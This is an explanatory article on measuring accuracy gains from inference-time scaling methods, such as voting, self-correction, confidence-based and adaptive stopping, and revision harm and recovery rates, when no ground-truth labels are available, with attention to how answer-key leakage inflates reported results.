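# Evaluating reasoning models without a verifier: how to measure accuracy gains when no correct answers are available at inference

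## What it means to evaluate a model that cannot check its answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It often gets more questions right when it uses more computation on each one. It can use that computation to revise a first attempt, sample many attempts and take a vote, or grade its own work. Researchers call this inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling, because the extra computation happens at inference, when the model is in use, and does not change the model.

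To find out whether one of these methods helps, an evaluator runs the model with and without it on a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, and compares the two accuracies. A deployed model has no known answers to consult, because the person asking usually doesn't have them either. As Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a language model. If the method uses the benchmark's answers at any step, the evaluator is measuring an accuracy that no user can get.

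### One question, five answers

A typical question in a grade-school math test set is how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and giving 5 pencils to each of 15 pupils. The teacher starts with 84 and hands out 75, which leaves 9. The 9 in the benchmark's answer key is the ground-truth label.

A model that samples five attempts, choosing its words with some randomness, might answer 69, 9, 19, 9 and 79. The 69 comes from giving each pupil one pencil, the 19 from a slip in the subtraction, and the 79 from handing out five pencils in all. The five answers form the candidate pool. The selection rule is the procedure that turns this pool into the one answer the user wants. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these the "candidate bank" and the "reducer" in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. They also require anyone using a voting or scoring rule to state in advance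 how it breaks ties and what it returns when no attempt contains a readable answer.

The most common selection rule is the plurality vote, which returns the most frequent answer in the pool. Here it returns 9, with two votes out of five. Most papers call this majority voting or self-consistency, but Hariri and colleagues prefer "plurality" because the winner may have less than half the votes, as it does here. The vote doesn't use the answer key. It returns the correct answer on this pool because the wrong answers differ from one another. If three of the five attempts had used one pencil per pupil, the vote would have returned 69.

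Another kind of selection rule scores each attempt and returns the one with the highest score. A verifier is any program or model that scores or checks an answer, such as a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to predict how good a response is), or a language model prompted to act as a judge. A score is reference-free if it is computed without the ground-truth label. If a second model reads the pencil problem and one attempt and rates the reasoning, its rating is a reference-free score. The average probability that the first model gave to its own words is also reference-free.

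An oracle is anything in the inference procedure that reveals whether an answer matches the label, even if it doesn't look like an answer key. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 responses to each of 120 competition mathematics problems from an open-weight Qwen3 model whose individual answers were correct 75.56% of the time. Plurality voting over the 80 responses raised accuracy to 78.33%. Selection by CompassVerifier, a small model that grades responses, raised it to 89.17%, but CompassVerifier receives the reference answer along with the question and the response. Anyone who mistook it for an ordinary verifier would credit it with a gain of 13.6 points, compared with 2.8 for voting. Hariri and colleagues report the 89.17% figure only as a diagnostic.

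Usage of the word "oracle" differs. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "oracle verifier" for a verifier with perfect accuracy, whatever information it works from. For judging an evaluation, the information matters more than the accuracy, so here a grader is an oracle if and only if it has access to the answer key, regardless of how accurate it is.

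### Where a label can enter

The standard protocol does not allow labels during inference. It allows them for tuning, but only on separate data, and for scoring afterwards.

Suppose that during inference a program compares the model's first answer, 69, with the answer key, finds a mismatch and prompts the model to try again. The second answer is 9, which matches, so the program stops. The transcript looks like self-correction, but the program detected the mistake, and by stopping at the match it kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Some early self-correction studies stopped their loops this way, and Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the gains disappeared without the answer key.

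Every procedure has settings to tune, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of samples, a threshold or a weight. Evaluators usually choose the values that give the best accuracy, which requires labels. The protocol allows this on held-out data, meaning labelled questions kept apart from the test questions. This restriction can matter. Saad-Falcon and colleagues scored responses with 33 reward models and judges. Weights fitted on all the test labels beat a plain average of the scores by up to 11.2 points, but when they fitted weights on 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly without labels and needs only 5 to 10 labelled questions. These come from the test set, a small breach of the protocol that a strict evaluator would repair by leaving them out of the final score.

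In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) tuned their selection rule, consilience, in the right order by fixing its three main settings on one model and one programming benchmark before running anything else. Their results table still includes that pairing, which is best set aside as tuning data.

*During scoring.* Once the procedure has returned 9 and finished, the evaluator opens the key and marks the answer correct. This is harmless as long as nothing flows back. An evaluator who looks at the score, changes the prompt and runs the same questions again has turned scoring into tuning. (Sometimes the evaluator has no key either, which is a separate problem of estimation.)

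### Tasks that come with a checker

A deployed system can check its answers on some tasks, and formal proof is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) explains that the kernel can be relied on because correctness depends on it alone, however strange a model's proof attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programs with formal specifications, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. The agents used Lean's feedback to revise their proofs until the kernel accepted them. This resembles retrying against an answer key, but it is legitimate because the kernel is also available when the system is in use.

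Code with complete tests can be checked almost as reliably. A program passes or fails when it runs, and the check is as sound as the tests are thorough. But programming benchmarks often show the model a few public tests and grade the final program on hidden ones. The hidden tests serve as the label, so a method that uses them to choose among programs is using an oracle.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that even a sound kernel does not check whether a formal statement correctly translates the ordinary-language one, and that a timeout does not refute the statement. In the pencil question, any kernel would accept a formal proof that 84 − 15 = 69, even though the 15 is wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) adds that many important tasks resist formalization altogether.

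The word "verifiable" can be confusing because a task that is easy to score may still offer nothing to check an answer against at inference. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) sort tasks by how one can verify them: competition mathematics by symbolic comparison, multiple-choice science by matching the output, code by execution, engineering design by a solver, and clinical advice by a judgement of meaning. This is a fair guide to how easily an evaluator can score each task. But the methods for mathematics and multiple-choice science both compare the output with a stored answer, which is unavailable at inference. The pencil question has the same problem, since a calculator could confirm the subtraction but not the reading of the problem.

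Such tasks have only imperfect verifiers, which can pass a wrong answer or reject a right one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OSVerify, a system that judges written solutions, aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a small tolerance. The gain from using an imperfect verifier depends on how closely its scores follow the truth. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), choosing the best of 4,096 candidates using scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2% of the gain that a sound verifier would have given.

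### What "verifier-free" can mean

Papers use "verifier-free" in at least three senses, and a result in one sense often fails to carry over to another.

In the broadest sense, a model cannot check its answers when no ground-truth label is used at inference. A method may still use a separate judge or reward model, as long as that scorer has not seen the label. Weaver, which uses dozens of outside scorers, fits this definition.

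A narrower sense rules out any external scorer. Kong and colleagues use this sense, since consilience ranks attempts using only the probabilities that the model computed while writing them. Giannone and colleagues call two of their methods "strictly verifier-free" for the same reason. Their third method steers the model with expert rubrics or hints, which they acknowledge is outside guidance. When the same rubric both steers and grades an answer, the gain should be grouped with the oracle results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, use a slightly different definition. Their "trained-verifier-free" methods include a judge, but it is the same model that wrote the answers.

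The remaining sense concerns training, where the correct answer is usually still available. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called VeriFree. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model reads a question $x$ and writes a reasoning trace $z$ and an answer $y$. A verifier then compares $y$ with the reference answer $r$ and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. VeriFree discards the model's answer, puts the reference answer after the trace, and uses the probability the model assigns to it, $\pi(r \mid x, z)$, as the reward. On the pencil question, a trace that ends in 84 − 75 makes "9" very likely and gets a reward near 1, while a trace that subtracts 15 gets a reward near 0.

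If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards agree on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = r\}\big] = \pi(r \mid x, z)$$

The left side is the average reward over all the answers the model might give after the trace $z$. VeriFree computes that average directly instead of sampling one answer, which usually makes its training signal less noisy and never makes it noisier. The equality fails when a correct answer can be written in several ways, such as 8/5 and 1.6. When Zhou and colleagues added the alternative forms to the training data, results improved slightly.

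Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models without a separate verifier model, using about 61,000 questions with short reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the same model trained with a verifier. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. This kind of training can therefore do without a verifier model, but it still needs the reference answers, which were supplied for every question.

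That distinction is easily lost. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) discusses VeriFree under label-free learning, beside methods that reward agreement among a model's own samples. Yang and colleagues classify it more exactly as "reference-anchored". A later method, *DARL* (2026), also uses "verifier-free" for a reward that depends on the reference answer. Conversely, *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains without any labels but with a verifier. The model's samples vote on an answer, and those that gave the winning answer earn a positive reward only if Lean verifies it.

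Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, give "verifier-free" another meaning, which is fine-tuning a model to imitate correct worked solutions without any reward signal. They prove that, under certain conditions on the base model, such training falls further behind reward-based training as computation at inference grows. The theorem compares training methods, so it is not evidence against plurality voting. They also count a single model that checks its own work as verifier-based, whereas Wang and colleagues would call it trained-verifier-free.

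| Method | Label at inference | Outside scorer at inference | Labels in training or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry until the key matches | Yes | No | None needed |
| Plurality vote | No | No | None needed |
| Consilience | No | No | One benchmark, to fix the settings |
| Weaver | No | Yes | 5 to 10 questions |
| VeriFree | No | No | Every training question |
| JURY-RL | No | No | None; Lean checks answers in training |

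From here on, we use "verifier-free" in the broadest of these senses, to mean that no ground-truth label is available at inference. We note when a method also uses no outside scorer.

### The quantity to measure

The gain from a method is the accuracy of the answer that the complete procedure returns, minus the accuracy of a stated baseline on the same questions. For $n$ questions,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i^{\text{method}} - c_i^{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

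where $c_i$ is 1 if the returned answer to question $i$ matches the label and 0 if it does not. If the baseline takes the first attempt at the pencil question, it returns 69 and scores 0. The vote returns 9 and scores 1, so this question adds 1 to the sum. A question that the baseline gets right and the method gets wrong takes 1 away.

"Complete" covers everything between the question and the returned answer, including the prompt, the sampling, any judge, the selection rule and the stopping rule. Hariri and colleagues treat the accuracy of this whole system as the basis for any claim about capability. They distinguish it from measures of the pool of sampled answers, such as pass@k. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it can include questions for which the person asking receives a wrong answer.

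The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the method, because the measured gain depends on both. In tests by Kong and colleagues on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved 65.7% with a single attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, selecting one by consilience gave a correct program 69.7% of the time, and an older rule that selects the attempt with the highest average confidence gave one 64.5% of the time. Consilience therefore gained 4.0 points over a single attempt and 5.2 points over the older rule, but only the second comparison holds the number of attempts equal.

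## Removing correct answers from the inference procedure

The gain formula compares returned answers with the key, so it gives the same number whether the model reached an answer by reasoning or with help from the key. An auditor therefore has to check what information was used for each decision in the procedure. Most of these decisions look harmless, such as whether to try again, when to stop, and which attempt to keep.

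### Self-correction with and without the key

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. Kim, Baldi and McAleer reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. Shinn and colleagues reported gains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Huang and colleagues reran these experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with similar prompts. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds. As in the earlier papers, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key.

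They then removed the comparison and let the model revise every answer, right or wrong, with no outside feedback. This is called intrinsic self-correction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Oracle stopping | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
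| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 200 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 200 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rises in every row with the oracle and in no row without it. The widest gap is for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy rises from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle but falls to 38.1% after one round without it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option. Oracle stopping hid this effect because correct first answers never reached the review step.

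Some of these differences amount to only a few questions, such as GPT-4's two-point oracle gain on GSM8K (four questions) and GPT-3.5's three-point gain on HotpotQA (three questions). The models are also long out of date, so the table is better evidence about the protocol than about what current models can do.

### How much guessing would gain

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the CommonSenseQA gain required a language model. They still used the correct answers to decide when to stop, but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet ruled out.

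The working below is our own. When the key rejects the first answer, four options remain. The guesser picks one, and if the key rejects that too, picks one of the last three. Both guesses miss with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so two rounds of guessing repair half of all errors. With $m$ options, $r$ rounds of guessing and a starting accuracy of $a$, the expected accuracy is

$$a_r = a + (1-a)\,\frac{r}{m-1}$$

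For GPT-3.5 this gives 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, and for GPT-4 it gives 82.0 + 18.0/2 = 91.0%. After four rounds both reach 100%. These are the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for their random baseline. (The formula in their text, read literally, has the first guess choosing among five options instead of four, so anyone rebuilding the control should use the version above.)

GPT-4 with the oracle reached only 85.5%. It first got 36 of its 200 questions wrong and then corrected 7 of them, while a guesser would have corrected about 18, probably because GPT-4, unlike the guesser, could repeat a rejected answer. GPT-3.5 did beat the guesser by 1.8 points, but guessing with the answer key would have produced the other 12.1 points of its 13.9-point gain.

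Without the answer key, the guesser has to replace every first answer, including the correct ones. After one round, it is right only when the first answer was wrong and the new guess is correct. For GPT-3.5, that happens on 24.2% × 1/4, or about 6%, of questions. With the key, which protects answers that were already right, the same guesser raises accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. An oracle gain on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning until the evaluator subtracts the gain from guessing.

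Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran a newer version of this control. They told five models from 2024 and early 2025 only whether their first answer to a four-option mathematics question was right or wrong. A random guess among the remaining three options would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral Large 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%. All five still scored higher with this oracle feedback than when they reflected without it. Llama gained 5.9 points even though it corrected errors at about half the rate of random guessing, partly because it almost never changed an answer that the oracle had confirmed.

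A math problem with a free-form answer has no list of options to guess from, so the matching control is resampling, which means fresh attempts with the same stopping rule and the same number of tries, but no feedback. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, applied this control to a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. They started from 252 programs that had failed and allowed five retries. Plain resampling succeeded in 68.3% of cases and feedback chosen to fit the type of failure succeeded in 85.3%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

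Feedback from other episodes, chosen where possible to describe a different type of failure, did just as well, at 86.1%, so even the remaining 17 points do not show that the model learned from its mistake. The useful part of the feedback was probably general advice about the task. When Aphale and Singh showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, it recovered only 21.4%, far fewer than when it started over.

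### Other ways for the key to get in

Stopping at a match is the best-known leak. An auditor should also look for these:

- The evaluator keeps whichever round scored best on each question, so the label does the selecting. (Picking one round number for the whole benchmark by its test accuracy is a milder case, and amounts to tuning on test labels.)
- The evaluator reruns only the questions that the model got wrong and adds the new successes to the score. Correct answers never face a second attempt, so the method cannot lose any. Retrying failures is legitimate if the deployed system can detect them. In the robot experiments the simulator did this, and a real robot would need its own reliable way to tell.
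- A programming agent receives the results of the hidden tests as feedback. An error message can include the expected output, which tells the agent much more than pass or fail.
- A verifier or judge has the reference answer in its prompt. Hariri and colleagues scored 104,160 responses to competition problems with two graders. CompassVerifier, which reads the reference answer, gave a correct response a higher score than a wrong one 98.3% of the time. A grader without the reference did so 87.1% of the time. (The two graders are different models, so the reference need not account for the whole difference.)
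- An agent carries written lessons from one task to the next, and labels help to decide what it writes down. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) deals with this openly. Its results table has a column showing whether the component that reviews past work could see ground-truth labels, and it reports an average improvement of 14.8% over the baseline agent without them.

Part of this audit can be automated. One test is to run the inference code on a copy of the benchmark with the answers deleted. If the code crashes, it was reading them. Code that runs may still use the answers when they are present, so a stricter test is to replace every answer in the key with a wrong one and check that the output is exactly the same.

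The stricter test needs care because, as Hariri and colleagues note, a model may not reproduce its own output exactly even when it always picks the most likely word. Batching and numerical precision can change which of two nearly tied words it picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. It is safer to store the attempts and scores once and rerun only the stopping and selection decisions with the altered answer key.

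Neither test catches a label that someone copied beforehand into a prompt, a set of notes or a separate grading service. To find such labels, the auditor has to read the prompts and the paper, including the appendices. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers put details of label use in less prominent sections.

### A leak found by its own authors

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) documents a leak in an earlier version of the same paper. The task is to draw a box around an object that a phrase describes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The model draws a box, sees it on the image, then redraws it twice. The earlier version reported 82.0% accuracy on 505 test images, against 79.6% for the original model's single attempt, and concluded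 that the iterative method was better.

For each image, the evaluation had kept whichever of the three boxes was closest to the true one. Tripathy and Krishnan rescored the same boxes using rules that a deployed system could follow. They did this for two models, one with supervised training only and one with further reinforcement learning.

| Which box the procedure returns | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning |
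|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| The last | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| The one where movement becomes small | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| The one closest to the true box (oracle) | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Every label-free rule that used the later boxes did worse than stopping at the first box. The model sometimes drew a better box later, but its confidence did not reliably identify that box, since confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with a box's actual overlap.

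They recommend that papers on iterative methods report the accuracy of the first attempt, of the best label-free rule from a list fixed in advance, and of the oracle. They define the honest gain as the accuracy of the best rule that iterates minus that of the first attempt. Using the figures above, the honest gain is −7.3 points for the first model and −3.2 for the second. They report −11.1 and −3.8, which leave out the confidence rule. Choosing the best of several rules by test accuracy makes some use of labels, which is a reason to settle on one rule beforehand. Here it doesn't change the conclusion, since every rule that iterates scored below the first attempt.

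### Stopping rules that do not need the key

A procedure that stops early is not suspect in itself, and a good stopping rule can save most of the cost of sampling. Hariri and colleagues give the condition it has to meet, which they call causal stopping. If $\tau$ is the number of attempts made when the procedure stops, then

$$\{\tau \le n\} \in \mathcal{H}_n$$

where $\mathcal{H}_n$ is everything revealed by the end of attempt $n$: the question, the first $n$ attempts, and any scores computed from them without the label. In other words, the decision to stop at attempt $n$ may not depend on later attempts or on whether an answer is correct.

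A stopping rule can violate this condition without using any correct answers. Suppose an evaluator samples 40 attempts, sees that the winning answer led from the twelfth attempt onward, and reports that the method needed only 12 attempts. The method could not have known to stop there, because the evaluator needed the other 28 attempts to see that the lead would last.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, a causal rule for plurality voting. The model produces one attempt at a time, and after each one the program counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$. It then estimates the probability that the leader is really the more common of the two. The program stops and returns the leader when that probability passes 0.95 or when it reaches a cap, which was 40 attempts in the reasoning tests.

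*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the probability. Ignore all the other answers, and let $t$ be the leader's share of the votes that the two would receive if sampling went on forever. If every value of $t$ was equally plausible at the start, then after the observed votes $t$ follows a Beta distribution, and the leader is truly ahead when $t$ is above one half:

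$$P = \frac{1}{B(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)}\int_{1/2}^{1} t^{\,v_1}(1-t)^{\,v_2}\,dt$$

The constant $B$ makes the total probability 1. After the five attempts at the pencil question, the answer 9 has two votes and the runner-up has one. That gives $P$ = 0.69, and sampling continues. If the next four attempts all give 9, $P$ rises to 0.81, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96, and the program stops after nine attempts instead of 40.

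Four identical answers at the start also suffice, with $P$ = 0.97. Most of the saving on easy questions comes from stopping this early. But the rule doesn't check whether the answer is correct, because $P$ is only the probability that the leading answer will stay ahead. A model that always gives each pupil one pencil will answer 69 four times, and the program will stop and return this wrong answer.

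Across 17 datasets and three models available at the time, Aggarwal and colleagues used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 76.2% with an average of 10 attempts per question and 76.4% with a fixed 40.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes later rules that change the test for stopping. One rule stops when all the answers in a recent window agree, and others divide a shared budget among many questions according to how uncertain each one is. The shared-budget rules use no labels, but they require the questions to arrive together, which may not happen in a deployed system.

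Checking $P$ after every attempt also creates a statistical problem, since each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. The 0.95 threshold therefore does not guarantee that the procedure picks the model's most common answer 95% of the time. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists newer rules built on anytime-valid inference, a kind of statistics whose error guarantees hold however often one checks. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and another that it is the single most common answer.

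*DeepConf.* Adaptive-Consistency can save only whole attempts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, also cut attempts short while the model is still writing them. Their method, DeepConf, works through each question as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete attempts as a warm-up.
2. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the program takes the model's probabilities for the few likeliest candidates and computes the negative average of their logarithms. This confidence is high when one candidate takes nearly all the probability, because the others are then tiny. The program averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its worst window.
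3. These 16 scores set a threshold. The strict version puts it where only the top 10% of the warm-up attempts pass, and the lenient version where 90% do.
4. The model starts further attempts. As soon as the current window falls below the threshold, the program cuts the attempt off, and that attempt gets no vote.
5. The attempts that pass vote, with more weight for higher confidence. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weight or when the number of attempts reaches a cap.

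All of these decisions, both within an attempt and between attempts, use only probabilities the model has already computed and answers it has already given, so the procedure can run without an answer key. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with a cap of 512 attempts, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens with the strict version than with a plain vote over 512 attempts, and its accuracy was 97.9% rather than 97.1%.

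Filtering by confidence does not always improve accuracy. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same model fell from 92.8% to 92.0%, and on a third, Qwen3-32B fell from 93.3% to 92.4%. Fu and colleagues name high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation. A strict threshold makes this problem worse because only a few very confident attempts are counted in the vote.

The experiments drew on a stored pool of 4,096 complete attempts per question. Evaluating a stopping rule by replaying it on stored attempts takes little compute, and it is sound as long as each decision to stop or continue depends only on the part of the attempt generated by that point.

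### What oracle results may be cited for

Huang and colleagues still see some value in oracle results. They point out that such a result can represent a system with a perfect verifier, and that in programming, tests can sometimes serve as one. Oracle results are also useful as upper bounds. If an oracle returns a correct answer whenever any attempt contains one, no other rule for choosing among the same attempts can be more accurate. In the box-drawing study, even a perfect checker would add only 2.4 points over the first attempt, which is a good reason to improve the boxes before building the checker.

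The bound covers only the attempts in question. GPT-4's 85.5% on CommonSenseQA was not the highest accuracy possible with the answer key, since guessing with the key reached 91.0% in the same number of rounds. The bound also becomes loose when the oracle's verdict goes into the prompt, as it did for Tao and colleagues, because the verdict changes what the model writes next. A loop without the verdict would produce different attempts, which could in principle be better.

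Tao and colleagues had a different, diagnostic purpose. They told the model which answers were wrong so that they could measure how well it fixes errors separately from how well it finds them. An oracle result supports that kind of claim well. It can also indicate what a deployed system would achieve with a real checker, provided the checker is about as accurate as the answer key and available for every question.

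An oracle result does not show that a model can correct itself, and it should not be listed in the same column as label-free results. Anyone who cites an oracle result should state alongside it what the label was used to decide, and give the score for guessing or resampling with the same number of tries.

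## Counting the answers a second attempt repairs and spoils

Without an answer key to show which answers are already right, a model that revises its work has to revise all of them. Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, and the change in accuracy is only the difference between the two. A method that repairs 5 answers and spoils 3 has the same net gain as one that repairs 50 and spoils 48, so an evaluator should count both.

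### Four transitions and two rates

Comparing the first and revised answers with the answer key puts every question into one of four groups. If the model first answers 69 to the pencil question and then changes it to 9, the question goes from wrong to right. If it starts with 9 and ends with 69, the question goes from right to wrong. The third group contains questions the model gets right both times, and the fourth contains those it gets wrong both times. A change from 69 to 19 belongs to the fourth group because both answers are wrong.

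Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives these counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The harm rate $H$ is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong, here 44/230 = 19.1%. The recovery rate $R$ is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, here 381/1,089 = 35.0%. If $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, revision loses a share $AH$ of all questions and wins back a share $(1-A)R$, so the gain is

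$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

For this model the gain is 28.89 − 3.34 = 25.55 points, which takes accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. (The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on the same benchmark in 2023. The first prompt or the answer extraction is probably at fault.)

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B had the same recovery rate, 35.0%, on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its harm rate was only 5.4%, but revision still lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. Its initial accuracy was 89.3%, so revision could spoil 2,921 right answers and repair only 349 wrong ones.

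Revision pays when $\Delta$ is positive, which means

$$H < R\,\frac{1-A}{A}$$

With $R$ = 35%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy improves as long as its harm rate is below 35%. At 75% the limit is 11.7%, and at 95% it is about 1.8%. This condition is equivalent to $R/H > A/(1-A)$, the rule that Liu and Meng recommend in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* for deciding whether to keep iterating. Reitich (2026) derives it independently in *Correction and Corruption* and points out how strict it becomes at high accuracy. At 95%, revision lowers accuracy whenever the harm rate exceeds 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the model repairs every error.

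### Why before-and-after accuracies are not enough

Many papers report only the accuracies before and after the second attempt, which give the difference between repaired and spoiled answers but not either count. Reitich calculates what can still be inferred from a 2023 result in which GPT-4, revising without access to the correct answers, fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The harm rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but the recovery rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. In the oracle version, GPT-4 rose to 195, and since the procedure never revised a right answer, it must have repaired exactly four.

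To get the counts, an evaluator has to save both answers to each question and score them by the same rule. The resulting rates depend on the whole setup, not just the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, two small open-weight models answered 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then after reading the other's worked solution. Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

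Extra context can do damage in a revision step too. Reitich took 357 programs by Llama 3.2 that already passed their tests and asked the same model to revise them. The model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also included material from Mistral. Because these programs had no failures to repair, the experiment measures only harm.

In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, the measured rates predicted accuracy after revision on new questions with an average error of 0.8 points, as long as the mix of difficulty stayed the same. When the new set contained only one level of difficulty, the error rose to 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each level cut it to 3.8 points.

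### What happens over several rounds

Suppose the model revises its answer again and again, seeing only the latest version each time, and that $R$ and $H$ stay the same. After round $t$, the right answers are those that were right and survived plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

$$A_t = (1-H)\,A_{t-1} + R\,(1-A_{t-1})$$

This is the recurrence in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, with their "confidence level" written as $1-H$ and their "critique score" as $R$. Accuracy stops changing when $A_t = A_{t-1}$. Calling that value $A^*$ and solving gives

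$$A^* = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

Subtracting $A^*$ from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by $1-R-H$, so

$$A_t = A^* - (1-R-H)^t\,(A^* - A_0)$$

The limit $A^*$ does not depend on the model's starting accuracy. With $R$ = 35% and $H$ = 5%, it is 87.5%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 65%, 74% and 79.4% in the first three rounds, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92%, 90.2% and 89.1%. The limit is also the break-even point for a single round, so revision raises accuracy exactly when the first attempt's accuracy is below $A^*$.

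Each round's gain is also $1-R-H$ times the previous round's gain, so transition counts from one round are enough to forecast accuracy in later rounds. At its GSM8K rates, Llama-3.1-8B would go from 43.0% accuracy after one round to 54.7% after two and 60.1% after three, with a limit of 64.7%.

An oracle that stops at every right answer sets $H$ to zero. The limit is then $R/R$, or 100%, for any positive recovery rate, and the share of wrong answers shrinks by the same factor each round:

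$$1 - A_t = (1-R)^t\,(1-A_0)$$

With $R$ = 35%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 94.2% after five rounds. Random guessing with the answer key reached 100% on CommonSenseQA for the same reason. When Yang and colleagues gave their models an oracle, accuracy rose to 100%, as the formula predicts.

Yang and colleagues tested the recurrence on eight models and eight benchmarks. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict the next rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones over five rounds. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4 Turbo, and their revision prompt only repeated the question, so the match may not hold for current models or for prompts that ask for a critique.

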